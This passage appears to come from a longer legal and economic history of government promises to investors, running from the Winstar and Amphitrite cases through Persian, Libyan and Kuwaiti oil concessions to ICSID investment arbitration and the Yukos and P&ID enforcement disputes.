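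The government also relied on the "sovereign acts" defence, which excuses it when a general law happens to disrupt one of its contracts. In the leading case, a buyer of army silk lost his profit because a railway embargo delayed the shipment, and he recovered nothing. Souter and two others refused the defence because Congress had known that it was cancelling the government's own bargains; one congressman had complained of "changing the rules in the middle of the game". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not join that part, but she agreed with the three on the narrower ground that everyone had expected the capital rules to change, as they did three times in 1982 alone, and that the contracts had put that risk on the government.

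Two details of the deals mattered a great deal. First, Congress had expressly authorized the insurer to guarantee buyers against loss, so the officials had the right to offer what they did. Second, a clause in each agreement made the accounting terms part of the contract, even though they were scattered through letters and board resolutions. The government argued that these terms only stated current policy, but Souter thought it would have been "madness" for the buyers to take on such debts for so little. Another thrift lost a similar case in 1991 because its contract expressly let the regulators change the capital requirements.

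The Court ruled for the thrifts seven years after the 1989 act. By then two of them no longer existed, and the cases still had to go back to a judge to work out the damages. In a later savings bank case, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals of such claims, upheld damages against the government, holding that it had breached an implied duty of good faith by legislating away contractual benefits.

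### The English rule

A company with a similar promise from the British government might have had no contract. During the First World War, when Britain was detaining neutral ships in its ports, the British legation in Stockholm assured the Swedish owners of the *Amphitrite* that the ship could leave again if it brought an approved cargo. The ship made one voyage safely, but on the next the authorities refused to let it leave. The owners eventually sold it and sued for damages.

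Mr Justice Rowlatt dismissed the claim in 1921. *Constitutional Issues Affecting Public Private Partnerships* (2006) quotes his statement that the government "cannot by contract hamper its freedom of action". He said its actions must depend on the needs of the community when the time comes, but accepted that an ordinary commercial contract would bind it like anyone else.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of this rule. Rowlatt's boundary is hard to find because a wartime contract for shells is both commercial and vital to the state. In 1948 Mr Justice Denning said that Rowlatt had not needed the rule, because the legation had only expressed an intention and had never meant to be bound. AUSPUBLAW's *Searle v Commonwealth* (2019), a commentary on an Australian case, criticises the rule for making an offending contract void, so that a court may tell the parties many years later that they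 never had one. In ordinary law, someone who makes two inconsistent contracts has broken one of them and must pay damages.

That last objection seems the strongest. Britain could have kept the *Amphitrite* in port and compensated its owners, which is roughly what the American court decided in *Winstar*. Rowlatt's rule is still in use, though. A claimant relied on it against the Defence Secretary in 2005, according to vLex's *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921). Even if British judges abandoned it, Parliament could override a valid contract by statute and refuse compensation.

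### What a promise of regulatory relief is worth

Governments often offer a company lighter regulation in return for something burdensome, such as rescuing a failing competitor or opening its records to inspectors. The company cannot count on the lighter regulation lasting. The Contract Clause binds the states but not Congress, and even against the states, *Stone* removes much of its protection where health and safety are at stake.

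The company may instead be able to secure compensation if it bargains for it. If an agency promises to "apply the present rules," the parties may later dispute whether it was only describing its policy. A promise to pay the company's added costs if the rules change is the kind that the Court enforced in *Winstar*, provided that a statute authorizes the agency to make it. Oil companies sought similar protection abroad through stabilisation clauses. Compensation is harder to secure for the loss of an exemption from fines or taxes, since repaying the money would recreate the exemption. It is also harder to secure when a court cannot estimate the value of the lost relief, which may be the case for the liability protection that some people propose for AI developers.

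It also matters which side performs first. By 1989 the thrifts had already absorbed the failing banks and could not give them back. A company in their position would do better to make its continuing duties conditional on the relief, so that it could stop performing if the government withdrew it. A government that wants inspections or safety tests to continue after a change of policy should resist that condition, or put the duties in a statute or licence that does not depend on the bargain.

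Governments can also limit the obligations they leave to their successors. A regulator might cap the compensation, let the promise expire after five years, or, as the states did after *Dartmouth*, reserve the power to amend it. Each limit makes the promise worth less to the company, which will offer less in return.

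## Why were oil concessions rewritten or cancelled?

The savings banks in *Winstar* could sue the American government in an American court and expect a fair hearing. Oil companies did not expect one in Persia or Libya, so they asked host governments to promise never to change the concession without the company's consent and to let arbitrators settle disputes. Governments rewrote or cancelled the concessions anyway, usually when their share looked small compared with the company's or a neighbouring country's, and when they believed they could sell the oil without the company. The promises mattered most afterwards, in deciding how much the government owed.

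### Sixteen per cent of the profits

Persia cancelled its first major concession before anyone had found oil there. In 1872 the shah gave Julius de Reuter, a British subject, a seventy-year monopoly over most of the country's minerals, railways and canals, but withdrew it after Russia and many prominent Persians objected. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran* recounts that Reuter pressed for compensation until 1889, when the British minister in Tehran helped him obtain a new concession for a bank.

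In May 1901 the next shah, who was short of cash, granted an oil concession to William Knox D'Arcy, an Englishman who had made his fortune in Australian gold. D'Arcy got the exclusive right to find and sell oil for sixty years throughout Persia, except in five northern provinces, which the shah left out to avoid offending Russia. In return, D'Arcy's company would pay £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 per cent of its annual net profits. Milestone Documents' *D'Arcy Concession* (1901) also exempts the company's land and exports from tax and sends disputes to arbitrators in Tehran. It contains no promise by Persia not to change the terms.

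D'Arcy had nearly run out of money by 1904, and the Scottish-owned firm Burmah Oil rescued him. His drillers struck oil in May 1908. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company took over the concession, and in 1914 the British government bought 51 per cent of the company for £2.2 million. A separate, secret contract secured fuel oil for the Royal Navy on very favourable terms.

The concession did not define "net profits". The company left out its foreign subsidiaries' earnings and deducted the navy's discount, so Persia bore part of the cost of Britain's cheap fuel. The company that owed the money also drew up the accounts, as with the East India Company's payments to the British public. In 1920 a British Treasury official negotiated an interpretation of the clause on Persia's behalf, but Reza Shah, who took the throne later in the decade, said the official had exceeded his authority.

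Talks on a new concession were close to success in 1932 when the company announced that the royalty for 1931 was £306,872, down from £1,288,312 for 1930. The company's profits had fallen by 36 per cent in the Depression, but Persia's royalty had fallen by 76 per cent. On 26 November the shah dictated a letter cancelling the concession and, as his prime minister remembered it, had the negotiation file thrown into the stove.

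### The 1933 agreement

The Persian government argued that it was not bound by a concession granted before the country had a constitution, but offered to negotiate a new one. Britain took the dispute to the League of Nations, whose mediator suspended the proceedings so that the two sides could talk. Sir John Cadman, the company's chairman, went to Tehran in April 1933 and settled the main points with the shah.

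Persia got £1 million for its past claims and a royalty that depended mainly on tonnage. The company recalculated the 1931 payment on the new basis and paid £1,339,132, more than four times its original figure. Cadman said afterwards that he felt "pretty well plucked", but he had extended the concession by thirty-two years and secured much stronger promises from Persia.

Brown, in *The Juridicial Implications of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company Case*, quotes the main clauses protecting the concession. The government could not annul the agreement, and neither legislation nor administrative measures could alter its terms. Arbitrators would settle differences "of any nature whatever". The concession could end only if it expired in 1993, the company surrendered it, or an arbitral tribunal cancelled it because the company had defaulted. According to the encyclopedia article *Anglo–Iranian Oil Company*,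 parliament's ratification also made the agreement politically harder to annul than a shah's private grant.

| | 1901 | 1933 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 60 years | To the end of 1993 | 25 years, with three possible extensions of five years |
| Area | About 480,000 square miles | 100,000 square miles by 1938 | About 100,000 square miles |
| Main payment to the state | 16 per cent of net profits | 4 gold shillings a ton, plus 20 per cent of dividends above a threshold | Half the profits |
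| Owner of the oil installations | The company | The company | The National Iranian Oil Company |

### Nationalisation

The fixed royalty protected Iran (called Persia until 1935) when oil prices fell, but did not increase when they rose. Iran's share of dividends was also vulnerable, because the British government taxed the company heavily and limited the dividends it could pay. Between 1945 and 1947, Britain collected about £48 million in tax from the company, while Iran received about £20 million for the oil. Venezuela was already taking half the profits of the oil companies that worked there.

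In July 1949 the company agreed to raise the royalty by half and make other payments, which together would have increased Iran's income for 1948 from £9.2 million to £18.7 million. Opposition deputies filibustered the bill until the parliamentary session ended. The government withdrew it in December 1950, and by then Mohammad Mossadegh's National Front was demanding nationalisation. Parliament approved nationalisation in principle in March 1951 and made Mossadegh prime minister in April. A law to take over the company's assets came into force on 1 May.

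The 1933 agreement had expressly forbidden this. Britain took up the company's case and asked the International Court of Justice to order Iran to arbitrate or, failing that, to declare the nationalisation unlawful. In July the Court told both sides to let the company keep operating under a joint supervisory board until the Court could decide. Iran rejected the order, saying the dispute was a domestic affair.

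### Why the concession was not a treaty

The Court could hear only disputes that both governments had agreed to submit. Iran had accepted its jurisdiction in September 1932, but only for disputes about treaties that Iran accepted after that date. Britain's treaties of 1857 and 1903 were therefore excluded. Britain also cited Iran's 1934 promise to Denmark to treat Danes according to international law, and claimed the same treatment for its own nationals. That claim failed because it relied on most-favoured-nation clauses in the two excluded treaties.

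Britain's remaining basis for jurisdiction was the concession itself, signed seven months after Iran accepted the court's jurisdiction. If the concession counted as a treaty, the court could hear Britain's case. British counsel argued that it was both a contract with the company and, because the League of Nations had helped to bring it about, a settlement between two governments.

The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952) and held by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. It called the agreement "nothing more than a concessionary contract". Britain was not a party to it, so Iran could not demand from Britain anything the company owed. The League's involvement did not change this. Iran had promised Britain only that it would negotiate with the company, and it had done so.

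Brown, writing before the judgment, thought the Court should look past the company to the British government, which owned most of its shares. He was right about the politics, but the shareholding gave Britain no rights or duties under the contract. The Court's British president, Sir Arnold McNair, voted with the majority. Potter, in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Jurisdiction)*, called the decision "commonplace and technical" and also sound. The decision left open whether Iran had breached the contract, and no tribunal ever settled the question.

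### The embargo, the coup and the consortium

The company also sued buyers of Iranian oil. A court in Aden ruled in its favour in January 1953, but courts in Venice, Rome and Tokyo ruled against it. Most buyers still avoided Iranian oil, and Iran's output fell from 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952. World production rose over the same two years by more than three times what Iran had been producing, as companies pumped more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq and the United States. Mossadegh's advisers had told him the West could not manage without Iranian oil.

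In February 1953 Britain and the United States offered to let Iranians run their oil industry, with the International Court to settle compensation, but Mossadegh refused. J. H. Bamberg, the historian of British Petroleum, thought the refusal was a great mistake because Mossadegh had already got everything he could. George McGhee, an American diplomat who spent some eighty hours talking with Mossadegh in 1951, doubted that any Iranian leader could have signed an agreement with a foreign oil company and survived the accusations of betrayal. Both men may be right. In August 1953 Mossadegh was overthrown in a coup that the American and British governments had helped to organise.

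The new government signed an agreement in 1954 with a consortium of Western companies. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, soon renamed British Petroleum (BP), held 40 per cent, Shell 14 per cent, a French company 6 per cent and five American companies 8 per cent each. Iran owned the installations and took half the profits, but the consortium ran the fields. BP received £25 million from Iran over ten years. Its new partners paid it £32.4 million in the first year, then made payments on the oil produced until these reached $510 million.

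The embargo and the coup preserved foreign control for a time, but not the 1933 terms. Early in 1973 Iran told the consortium that it would not extend the agreement beyond 1979, and that the members would then be ordinary customers. The companies maintained that they had a right to the extensions, but that July they gave up management of the industry in exchange for a privileged position as buyers. The approaching expiry date had given Iran the kind of leverage that Parliament once had over the East India Company.

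### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that such reversals happen because a company's bargaining power falls once it has built something it cannot move. He called this the obsolescing bargain.

Suppose an oilfield costs $1 billion to develop and then yields $300 million a year after running costs. Before it builds, the company demands $200 million a year so that it can recover the $1 billion, earn a return and make up for the dry wells it has drilled elsewhere. That leaves $100 million a year for the government. Once the field is producing, the company cannot recover the $1 billion by leaving. If it would get nothing for leaving, it is better off staying for $20 million a year. The government can then raise its share from $100 million to $280 million without losing the company.

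A company that expects this may never build. If the government kept its word for five years and then cut the company to $20 million, the company would by then have recovered its $1 billion but earned nothing for the risk. It would have reason to demand most of the early income, or a promise that the government could not easily break. (AI data centres, which are also expensive to build, raise a similar question.)

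Kuwait's treatment of the American Independent Oil Company, or Aminoil, fits the theory well. According to the award in *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982), the company began in 1948 with a sixty-year concession and a royalty of $2.50 a ton. Kuwait taxed its income at 57 per cent from 1961 and at 80 per cent under a draft agreement of 1973. Late in 1974 the Gulf states adopted a royalty of 20 per cent and a tax of 85 per cent. Aminoil said it would lose money on every barrel on those terms, but kept negotiating. In 1977 it asked for a profit of $18 million to $20 million a year, and Kuwait offered $7.5 million. In June the company offered to give up its installations free of charge and work for a fee. Kuwait ended the concession in September.

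But sunk investment explains only part of this. The official price of oil quadrupled in 1974, and Aminoil's profits rose about tenfold between 1973 and 1976 even as Kuwait tightened the terms. Kuwait was also applying decisions by the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) that covered many companies. A government facing only one company might have obtained less.

Iran's experience fits the simple version even less well. In 1951 the company had enormous fixed investments at Abadan and in the oilfields, which should have put it in its weakest position. Yet Iran could not sell the oil, because the company could frighten off buyers and other producers could replace the supply. The company's power came from the market, so Iran did not gain that power by nationalising the wells.

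The theory also implies that new investors should get better terms than old ones, because they can still walk away. After 1957 the reverse happened in Iran. ENI, the Italian state oil company, was shut out of the consortium and accepted terms that gave Iran 75 per cent of the profits, while the consortium was still paying 50 per cent. In 1965 five groups of companies paid Iran more than $180 million in cash bonuses for the right to explore offshore. They had built nothing there yet, but they were competing with one another for promising areas.

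Vernon's idea is therefore best read as a claim about what each side can do without the other. Fixed investment weakens a company's bargaining position, but control over buyers or scarce skills can protect it. Kuwait left a Japanese company's concession in place in 1977 partly because it was offshore and Kuwait lacked the expertise to run it.

### Three arbitrators and one Libyan contract

Companies tried to prevent changes to their concessions with stabilisation clauses. The simplest of these freeze the terms unless both parties agree to change them. Libya's standard concession, based on its Petroleum Law of 1955, had such a provision in clause 16. Another clause provided for arbitration. If Libya would not appoint an arbitrator, the company could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

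On 7 December 1971 Libya nationalised BP's interests there. It complained that Britain had failed to stop Iran from occupying three islands in the Persian Gulf, which had nothing to do with how BP ran its oilfield. In September 1973 Libya took 51 per cent of nine other companies' interests. The following February it took the rest from three of them: the Texaco subsidiary TOPCO, its partner CALASIATIC, and the Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO). Libya refused to take part in the arbitrations that followed, so a sole arbitrator decided each one after hearing only the companies.

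| Arbitration | What the arbitrator decided about the takeover | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| BP, 1973 | Libya had broken the concession and acted for unrelated political reasons | Damages, with the amount left for a later stage |
| TOPCO and CALASIATIC, January 1977 | The stabilisation clause bound Libya for the term of the concession | Return of the concession |
| LIAMCO, April 1977 | Libya could nationalise, but owed compensation for ending the contract early | About $80 million |

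Gunnar Lagergren, the Swedish judge who decided BP's case, condemned the takeover but would not order Libya to return the concession. He found no settled rule that required restitution, and he noted that tribunals free to choose a remedy had generally awarded money. BP asked him to reopen the case, but in August 1974 he ruled that he had no power to do so.

René-Jean Dupuy, a French law professor, reached the opposite result for TOPCO. He reasoned that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise, so it cannot cite sovereignty as a reason to break that promise. The Permanent Court had said in 1928 that reparation should, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of an unlawful act. Dupuy treated restitution as the normal remedy unless it was impossible, and added that Libya's civil code also gave performance of a contract priority over damages. His award strongly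 supported the theory that an investment contract can be exempt from the host state's law.

The Lebanese jurist Sobhi Mahmassani decided *Libyan American Oil Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977). He accepted that a state may nationalise its resources, but he treated the concession as a property right that the state had to pay for taking.

Different facts explain some of the disagreement. Libya singled out BP to punish Britain, but in 1973 it took over many companies. Dupuy and Mahmassani, however, reached different results within three months of each other on the same decrees and nearly identical contracts, and no higher court could reconcile their decisions.

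von Mehren (1981), in *International Arbitrations between States and Foreign Private Parties*, defended Dupuy and criticised Lagergren for worrying about whether Libya would obey. In his view, an arbitrator should declare the right remedy and leave enforcement to others. He had been one of TOPCO's lawyers, so his preference is no surprise. Lagergren's caution looks better in hindsight, because the companies never got their concessions back. Libya settled with TOPCO and CALASIATIC for crude oil worth $152 million. LIAMCO had to ask courts in France and the United States to enforce its award.

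### Does the clause forbid nationalisation?

Aminoil's case gave arbitrators a better chance to answer this question because Kuwait took part. In 1979 it agreed to a new arbitration in Paris before three arbitrators and hired experienced international lawyers, including Martin Hunter. *Aminoil Revisited* (Hunter and Sinclair, 2005) reports that the company claimed nearly $2.6 billion for the loss of the concession and another $423 million in overpaid royalties and taxes.

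Article 17 prohibited the ruler from annulling the concession by legislation, by administrative measures "or by any other act whatever". Kuwait argued that Britain's protectorate had imposed the clause before Kuwait was fully sovereign, but the tribunal replied that Kuwait had confirmed it twice since independence. The tribunal also rejected the argument that the clause merely repeated ordinary contract law, because a state, unlike a private party, can legislate its way out of a contract, and the clause existed to protect the company from that power.

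Even so, the majority held that Kuwait had not broken Article 17. They said a state could promise not to nationalise, but only expressly and for a limited period. Article 17 did not mention nationalisation, and sixty years was an especially long period. The majority therefore read the clause as a ban on confiscation, meaning a takeover without proper compensation. They added that the concession had changed over three decades as the company accepted one revision after another, and that by 1977 Kuwait had a right to end the contract if it paid compensation.

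Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the third arbitrator and a former judge of the International Court, agreed with the award but not with this reading. He thought the clause covered any measure that ended the concession early, and that compensation could not make a forced takeover consistent with it. The lawyer F. A. Mann called the majority's interpretation "a blatant distortion of plain language". Both were probably right about the wording, since "any other act whatever" is hard to read as "any act for which the ruler does not pay".

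The majority's rule in *Aminoil* has a sensible purpose, which it shares with the American unmistakability rule and the decision in *Winstar*. Under the rule, a generally worded stabilisation clause does not stop a later government from taking over the country's oil industry, but it strengthens the company's claim to be paid.

The tribunal valued Aminoil's business at about $206 million and deducted $123 million that the company owed Kuwait. Interest and an allowance for inflation raised the remaining $83 million to $179 million. Kuwait sent a cheque within a couple of weeks. It could afford to pay promptly because, according to Hunter and Sinclair, the assets were worth many times the award.

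The 1948 concession also had a stabilisation clause that protected Kuwait, which linked the dollar payments it received to gold, much as Serbia's bonds had done. The parties removed the link in their 1973 agreement, but Aminoil argued in the arbitration that this agreement was invalid. Kuwait replied that the gold clause would then still be in force. Because gold had risen from $35 an ounce to more than $200, Kuwait calculated that Aminoil would owe it about $1.9 billion. The tribunal upheld the 1973 agreement, which may have spared Aminoil that debt.

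### Kept promises and unequal bargains

The companies argued on moral grounds that they had taken the risk. D'Arcy came close to ruin before his drillers found oil, and a government that renegotiates only after a success takes the reward without having shared that risk. If states could cancel at will, they would also find it harder to attract new investors.

Host states argued that many of these concessions had never been fair. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Kuwait's ruler had promised Britain that he would not grant an oil concession without its consent. In 1948, Aminoil obtained a sixty-year concession from Kuwait for less than $8 million in initial payments. A ruler who needed money, and whose protector chose the bidders, could hardly speak for future citizens. Kuwait's 1962 constitution declared all natural resources the property of the state.

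The United Nations General Assembly tried to accommodate both sides in Resolution 1803 of 14 December 1962. The resolution recognised the "inalienable right" of states to dispose of their natural resources in their national interest. A state could nationalise for reasons of public utility, security or national interest but had to pay "appropriate compensation". The resolution also called on states to observe in good faith the investment agreements they had freely entered into.

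Dupuy and the Aminoil tribunal both accepted Resolution 1803 as a statement of existing law. They did not give the same weight to the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the Assembly adopted in 1974 over the reservations of industrialised countries. The Charter would have left compensation largely to the nationalising state's own law. Resolution 1803 itself did not settle whether a state could nationalise after freely promising not to, so Dupuy could rely on the promise and the Aminoil majority on the right to nationalise with compensation.

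The word "freely" is also open to argument. The claim of inequality is strongest against the D'Arcy concession, which a shah granted with no parliament to question him. It is weaker against Kuwait's later agreements and weakest in Libya, which was already independent when it wrote its 1955 law. That law capped the area each company could hold and made companies hand back part of it within fixed periods. Von Mehren points out that the Libyan government publicly reaffirmed clause 16 when it renegotiated the concessions in 1966.

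A better contract might have allowed for change from the start, and Aminoil's 1961 agreement had an article meant to do this. If other governments in the Middle East came to receive better terms generally, the company had to consult the ruler of Kuwait about whether a change would be fair to both sides. The tribunal found that both sides had negotiated in good faith under this article, but they still ended more than $10 million a year apart. The article required them to talk but named nobody to set the terms if they failed to agree. The arbitrators said they could not rewrite the agreement. But when they settled the accounts, as Hunter and Sinclair explain, they allowed Aminoil a reasonable return of $10 million a year and treated its estimated profits above that as due to Kuwait under the Gulf states' 1974 terms. Foreign investors increasingly looked for protection outside their contracts,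 in treaties between their home states and the countries where they invested.

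## What did investment treaties and arbitration change?

Investment treaties gave foreign companies the right to bring a host state before an international tribunal, which the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company lacked in 1951. Companies can do this without having a contract with the state or persuading their own government to take up the case. But the treaties place almost all of their duties on states, and a state that is prepared to bear the consequences can still refuse to pay an award.

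West Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959. According to *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026), states have since concluded more than 2,500 investment treaties, counting the investment chapters of trade agreements. Typically, each government promises not to favour local companies over investors from the other country, and to compensate those investors for any property it takes. This can include indirect expropriation, where the investor still owns its business but the state has made it nearly worthless. Governments also promise "fair and equitable treatment", a vague phrase that tribunals have interpreted as protection against arbitrary decisions, unfair procedures and broken assurances.

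### How a claim works

The *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes* (1965) created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group. ICSID had 158 member states by the end of 2025, according to its *Carga de Casos del CIADI* (2026). A member state is obliged to arbitrate a dispute only if it has separately consented in writing. States usually give this consent in an investment treaty, as a standing offer to every investor from the other country. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim, and after that neither side can withdraw its consent unilaterally.

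Some states make the same offer of arbitration to all foreign investors in their own legislation. UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025) warns that broadly worded offers expose a state to much the same claims as a treaty does. Investors have brought nine out of ten cases under these laws against developing economies.

Suppose a government cancels the licence of a foreign-owned power station. The owner sends a request to ICSID's secretary-general, who registers it unless the dispute is plainly outside the Centre's jurisdiction. Each side normally appoints one arbitrator, and they agree on a third. If any seat is still empty after 90 days, either side can ask the president of the World Bank to fill it, so the state cannot block the case by refusing to appoint anyone. The case can also continue if the state stays away, but the tribunal must still examine the claim.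 The owner's home government may not bring its own claim unless the host state ignores the award.

The losing side cannot appeal. It can ask a new three-person committee to annul the award on any of five grounds, such as that an arbitrator was corrupt or that the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers, but an ordinary mistake of law is not one of them.

Article 54 requires every member state to enforce the sums awarded as if its own courts had given a final judgment, so the power station's owner can go to court in any member state where the host state has property. The duty covers only money, so an order to give back a concession, like the one Dupuy made against Libya, would not qualify.

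Article 55 of the ICSID Convention leaves each country's law on state immunity unchanged. Creditors can usually seize property that a foreign state uses for commerce, but not its embassies or its tax revenue. In 1986, a timber company, LETCO, won an ICSID award against Liberia. An American court recognised the award but refused to let the company collect the registration fees that shipowners owed Liberia, because these were a form of tax.

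### When a broken contract breaks a treaty

Many treaties contain an umbrella clause, in which each state promises to observe its commitments to the other's investors. Such a clause appears to turn a breach of contract into a breach of international law. SGS, a Swiss inspection company, brought claims under two of these clauses and received conflicting rulings within six months. Pakistan and the Philippines had hired it to inspect goods before shipment, which helped customs officers charge the right duty. Pakistan ended its contract early, and SGS alleged that the Philippines owed it about $140 million in fees.

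In August 2003 the tribunal in *SGS v. Pakistan* refused to treat every breach of contract as a breach of the treaty. It thought two governments that intended such a drastic result would have said so much more plainly, reasoning that is close to the American unmistakability rule. It also worried that the broader reading would let investors ignore the dispute procedure they had accepted in their contracts, in this case arbitration in Pakistan. The Swiss government, which had negotiated the treaty, wrote to ICSID to object to the tribunal's narrow reading.

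The tribunal in *SGS v. Philippines* disagreed in January 2004, holding that a state breaches the treaty when it fails to honour a binding commitment in a contract. But SGS had agreed to take contract disputes to the Philippine courts, so the tribunal suspended the case until those courts, or the parties, had settled how much the Philippines owed.

The second reading fits the words better, since the first gives an umbrella clause very little effect. But it had limited practical value for SGS, because under it the company had to return to the courts of the state it was suing. Later tribunals have disagreed on the question, and no higher court can settle it. An investor with enough bargaining power can avoid the problem by naming ICSID in the contract as the forum for disputes. ICSID's *Reaching Further, Working Closer* describes a study of 175 cases brought under such contracts, which found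 that they lasted 40 months on average, compared with 47 for ICSID cases generally.

### How often investors win and states pay

HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026) reports that ICSID had registered 1,118 cases by 30 June 2026, 60 of them in the preceding year. It administered 363 cases during that year, more than in any previous year. Bilateral treaties were the basis for 62 per cent of the new cases and contracts for only 8 per cent.

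The parties settled or dropped 37 per cent of the cases that ended that year. Tribunals decided the rest, and investors won at least part of their claim in 37 per cent of those decisions, down from 57 per cent a year earlier. They received no damages in 70 per cent of the decisions, compared with an average of 55 per cent over ICSID's history. One year's figures rest on a few dozen cases, so the drop may not last. In about two-thirds of all ICSID cases that ended in damages, the tribunal awarded half the claim or less.

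Nobody publishes a complete record of payments, partly because many states settle privately after losing. Lawyers who have surveyed the known awards generally conclude that most states eventually pay or settle, with important exceptions. Argentina lost a series of cases over its response to the 2001 financial crisis and for years insisted that the winners apply to its own courts for payment. In 2012 the United States suspended trade preferences for Argentine goods over two unpaid awards. Argentina settled those and three others the following year, at a discount and largely in government bonds. Pressure from an investor's home government had achieved more than the threat of asset seizure, although the ICSID system was meant to keep home governments out of such disputes.

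Some investors who won awards are still waiting to be paid. In October 2026 a French water company paused its American lawsuit to collect about $40 million from Argentina, according to Law360's *French Water Co. Agrees To Hold $40M Argentina Award Suit*, while Argentina sought a Supreme Court hearing in a similar case. Spain has not paid investors who sued over its cuts to renewable energy subsidies, and it can point to a March 2025 European Commission decision that paying one of these awards would itself be illegal state aid.

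### Fifty billion dollars against Russia

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company until the tax authorities sent it enormous tax bills and the state auctioned its main production business. Three companies that had held most of its shares brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments. Russia had signed the treaty but never ratified it. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the companies about $50 billion.

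The claimants did not use ICSID, so Article 54 did not help them. Dutch courts could set the awards aside because the arbitration had taken place in the Netherlands, and courts elsewhere could refuse enforcement on the limited grounds in the New York Convention of 1958. A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016, but an appeal court restored them in 2020. Russia lost its final Dutch appeal in October 2025. By then, interest had raised the debt above $65 billion, according to the shareholders' representatives quoted in the Associated Press article *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia's final appeal in $50B Yukos case* (2025).

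The shareholders now have to find property they can seize. On 2 March 2026 the English Commercial Court rejected Russia's objections to enforcement, except for about $50 million in legal costs, according to BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026). Russia appealed, and in October the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million in security. The court found a "real risk" that Russia would refuse to pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. Meanwhile, a federal court in Washington was considering whether to pause the American case until an appeal court decided the same question in another case, as Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case* reports.

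The largest target is in Belgium, where the Brussels securities depository Euroclear holds most of the Russian central bank's frozen assets. The central bank values them at about €200 billion, including lost earnings. In February 2026 two of the shareholder companies asked a Brussels court to let them seize Russian assets at Euroclear that had a commercial purpose. The court refused in March, and their appeal was still pending in the autumn, according to ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026), a report by a Russian state news agency. The companies also tried to join the central bank's lawsuit against the European Union's freeze on its assets, but the EU's General Court refused their request on 29 September.

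Twelve years after the awards, Russia has not paid. Argentina had more reason to pay, because it wanted to borrow abroad again and had trade preferences to lose. Russia is already under heavy sanctions, so leaving the awards unpaid does it little further harm.

### The gas plant that nobody built

Nigeria nearly had to pay damages under a contract that its own officials had helped to corrupt. In 2010 it agreed to supply gas for twenty years to Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. P&ID was to build a plant, process the gas, return most of it free of charge for power stations and keep the valuable liquids. Nigeria never supplied any gas, and P&ID never built the plant. P&ID took Nigeria to arbitration in London under the contract itself, so it did not need a treaty. In January 2017 the tribunal awarded it $6.6 billion for lost profits,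 plus 7 per cent interest (Commercial Court, *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, 2023). By 2023 the debt had passed $11 billion.

On 23 October 2023 Mr Justice Robin Knowles upheld Nigeria's challenge to the awards. According to egalegal's *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, he found that P&ID had given the tribunal false evidence, bribed a Nigerian official to keep important facts hidden, and improperly obtained Nigeria's confidential legal documents. The tribunal would have decided differently if it had known about this conduct. Fenwick Elliott's *The English High Court sets aside multibillion-dollar arbitral award* stresses how unusual the facts were, because English law requires such a challenge to show a "serious irregularity" that has caused substantial injustice.

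English judges do not treat every allegation of corruption this way. In the Yukos case, Russia argued that the shareholders had acquired their investment through fraud and bribery. The High Court ruled that this was a matter for the arbitrators and no reason to refuse enforcement (WilmerHale, *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation*, 2026). P&ID, by contrast, had deceived the tribunal itself, so the tribunal could not have dealt with the problem.

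Nigeria was fortunate that the arbitration took place in London, where a court could hear its evidence. It would have had narrower options for challenging an ICSID award. Under the ICSID Convention, a party that discovers a decisive new fact can ask for revision, but only within 90 days of the discovery and three years of the award. Fraud by the other party is not in itself a ground for annulment, though a committee can annul an award if it regards the fraud as a serious departure from proper procedure.

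Companies can also lose a claim because of corruption that involved a head of state. World Duty Free, which ran airport shops in Kenya, admitted that it had obtained its contract by paying President Daniel arap Moi $2 million, and an ICSID tribunal dismissed its claim in 2006 because of the bribe. The ruling denies companies help in enforcing corrupt contracts, but it also let Kenya's government escape liability even though its president had taken the money.

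### Can a state claim against the investor?

Investors have started almost all of ICSID's cases. The Convention allows either side to file, and Gabon filed against a company in 1976. But a state needs the company's consent, which a treaty does not provide in advance because the company has not signed it. A government that wants to sue an investor must therefore usually rely on a contract in which the investor agreed to arbitration, or go to its own courts.

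Once an investor has filed a claim, Article 46 of the Convention allows the state to bring a counterclaim if it arises directly from the same dispute and falls within the consent both parties gave.

| Case | Awarded to the investor | Awarded to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Urbaser v. Argentina, 2016 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Burlington v. Ecuador, 2017 | About $380 million | About $42 million |
| Perenco v. Ecuador, 2019 | About $449 million | About $54 million |

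Urbaser, a Spanish company, owned part of a business that held a concession to supply water and sewerage in Greater Buenos Aires. It blamed Argentina's emergency measures when the concession failed. Argentina replied that the business had violated the human right to water by not making the investments it had promised. The tribunal agreed to hear this counterclaim because the treaty let either party submit a dispute, and it rejected the idea that companies can never have duties under international law. But it thought the state had the duty to provide water. A company might have to refrain from destroying people's access to water, but it had no general duty to supply water unless a contract or domestic law imposed one.

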